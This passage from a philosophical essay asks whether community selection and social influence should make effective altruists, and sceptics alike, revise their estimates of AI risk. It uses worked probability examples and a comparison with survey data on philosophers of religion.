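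Under Vavova's principle, Ruth needs evidence that the group was likely to mislead her. The fact that she would have believed otherwise in the choir isn't enough. She can look for this evidence without deciding whether AI is dangerous. Perhaps the reading list had nine works by believers and one by a critic, or the people who raised objections stopped coming. Perhaps the leader was so charismatic that students would have accepted whatever she taught. Vavova calls this a guru effect and notes that it can also work in a person's favour. If Quine had been magnetic and his Oxford rival A. J. Ayer a bore, Cohen would have had reason to trust his Oxford views more than the ones he would have picked up at Harvard.

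Vavova gives no formula for how far to revise, because that depends on how likely the influence is and what it does. A simple approach is to average the estimate Ruth has now with the one she would give if the group had not distorted her judgement, weighting each by its probability. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the group misled her, and that without the distortion she would have stayed at 2%, her revised estimate is:

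(0.3 × 2%) + (0.7 × 20%) = 14.6%

She would be somewhat less worried, but still far more worried than before she joined. She would return to about 2% only if she were nearly certain that the group had misled her.

Often the evidence will be too vague for such a calculation. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses what he calls gray cases, in which learning about an influence on a belief makes a person worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person then has a reason to address the worry. For example, Ruth could keep her estimate while she spends a month reading the best critics she can find.

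### Joining with the belief and acquiring it inside

These principles apply differently to a member such as Daniel, also invented, who had worried about AI for years before he heard of effective altruism. Selection brought him into the community, but joining didn't cause his belief, so he would have been just as worried if he had joined the choir instead. He loses only the reassurance of being surrounded by people who agree with him, because the community would contain such people whether or not they were right. But if he got his belief from LessWrong at sixteen, he can ask the same questions about LessWrong that Ruth asks about her reading group.

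Ruth's position is harder to defend because membership did change her mind, as it may have done for many other members. But a doctor would know much less about vaccines if she had never gone to medical school, and nobody thinks this counts against what she knows. An influence that gives someone good reasons for a belief helps her, even if she came across it by chance.

A community can also supply good reasons for a belief and leave out equally good reasons against it. Hypnosis gives a person no reasons worth keeping, but one-sided reading gives her real arguments. Ruth can keep what she has learned, but she needs to find the objections she missed.

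Her receptiveness before she joined is another possible source of error. If clever arguments for surprising conclusions have often convinced her and then turned out to be wrong, she has independent evidence that she is too easy to persuade. The community would then have caused her belief only because she already had this trait, which also explains why she enjoyed the reading group enough to stay.

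Knowing about an influence may not remove it. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, describes experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which people with graduate degrees in philosophy judged moral dilemmas. The order in which they read the dilemmas affected which general principles they later endorsed, even when the researchers encouraged them to reflect. So even if Ruth resolves to judge the case for AI risk afresh, she may still find it more convincing than she should.

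### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are a useful comparison because they are experts whose views differ sharply from those of other philosophers. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* cites the PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of academic philosophers, in which about 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism. In an earlier round of that survey, 70 of 101 philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, the belief that God exists. Believers could explain this by saying that the people who know the arguments best find them convincing, while atheists could say that religious people are more likely to choose the subject.

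De Cruz surveyed academic philosophers of religion, including graduate students, and asked whether their religious beliefs had changed. Seventeen had lost their religious belief, often as undergraduates who had come across philosophical objections, and 13 had gone the other way. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, argues that these totals are misleading because the survey included far more theists (85) than atheists and agnostics (33). He calculates that 20% of the theists lost their belief and 39% of the others gained religious belief, so that philosophers of religion are nearly twice as likely to move towards theism as away from it.

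The figures of 85 and 33 seem to describe what people believed when they took the survey, not what they believed at the start. If so, working backwards gives these numbers:

| | Theists now | Atheists and agnostics now | Total at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theists at the start | 72 | 17 | 89 |
| Atheists and agnostics at the start | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Total now | 85 | 33 | 118 |

On these numbers, 19% of the original theists lost their belief and 45% of the original non-theists became theists, which makes Rasmussen's contrast even stronger. But the number of theists fell from 89 to 85, so changes of mind among these people can't explain why theists are so common in the field. Theists were already the large majority at the start, as one would expect if they are common in the field mainly because of who enters it.

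Converting may make people more likely to enter the field, so the 45% doesn't show that the arguments for God are especially persuasive either. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 non-religious philosophy students come to believe in God. If a third of the converts specialise in philosophy of religion, along with 2% of the other 970, the field will gain 10 converts and about 19 people who didn't convert. About a third of these entrants will be converts, compared with 3% of the original students. The survey also misses people who lost both their faith and their interest in the subject, so it probably understates how many people lost their faith.

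De Cruz relied on what people remembered and chose to report. She expected them to understate irrelevant influences, partly because philosophers like to think that arguments guide them. She also cited two studies in which theists gave higher ratings to arguments for God and atheists to arguments against. If the beliefs came first, bias in who enters a field can affect how the field weighs its evidence as well as how its members vote. De Cruz concluded that irrelevant factors definitely influence philosophers of religion and, more tentatively, that this should worry them.

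Most of these philosophers seem to have started with the belief that now dominates their field, while many effective altruists became concerned about AI after joining. Selection on entry is therefore a weaker explanation of what effective altruists believe. But the same caution applies to their conversions, since members who were never persuaded may have been more likely to leave before anyone surveyed them.

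### Selection affects sceptics too

Selection and social influence can also help explain why some people aren't worried about AI. An engineer who comes to believe that her work could kill everyone has a strong reason to quit, so the engineers who remain will tend to be less worried. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-run questions, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right. Someone whose friends all laugh at the idea of dangerous machines would probably take it more seriously if they had different friends.

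Cohen thought that this kind of doubt can affect unbelievers as well. He imagined identical twins, separated at birth, who meet at the age of twenty and find that one is a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. Each realises that she would probably hold her sister's views if she had grown up in her sister's home. The twins still agree about Jesus and God, but a Jewish sister would disagree with them about Jesus, and an atheist sister would disagree about God. Meeting her sisters might shake the atheist's confidence too.

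A critic therefore can't dismiss concern about AI because of its origins and then treat a lack of concern as the neutral starting point. If every belief with an accidental origin were unjustified, the critic's own beliefs would be unjustified too. This generalises Wiblin's complaint that Matthews had left nobody whose judgement could count.

The two sides can still differ in reliability despite this symmetry. Vavova's principle requires each person to consider evidence about their own situation, and one side may find much more reason for doubt. A reading list chosen by people who want to recruit the reader is a more specific reason for doubt than the general tendency to think like one's friends.

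Equal doubts can also have very unequal effects. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% but thinks, as Ruth does, that there is a 30% chance that her surroundings misled her. If she would otherwise have said 5%, her revised estimate is:

(0.3 × 5%) + (0.7 × 0.1%) = 1.57%

The doubt lowers Ruth's estimate by about a quarter and multiplies the sceptic's by nearly sixteen. The sceptic could reject this increase if she had good reason to think that an undistorted judgement would also be close to 0.1%. Otherwise, she can keep such a low estimate only if she is very confident that her background did not mislead her.
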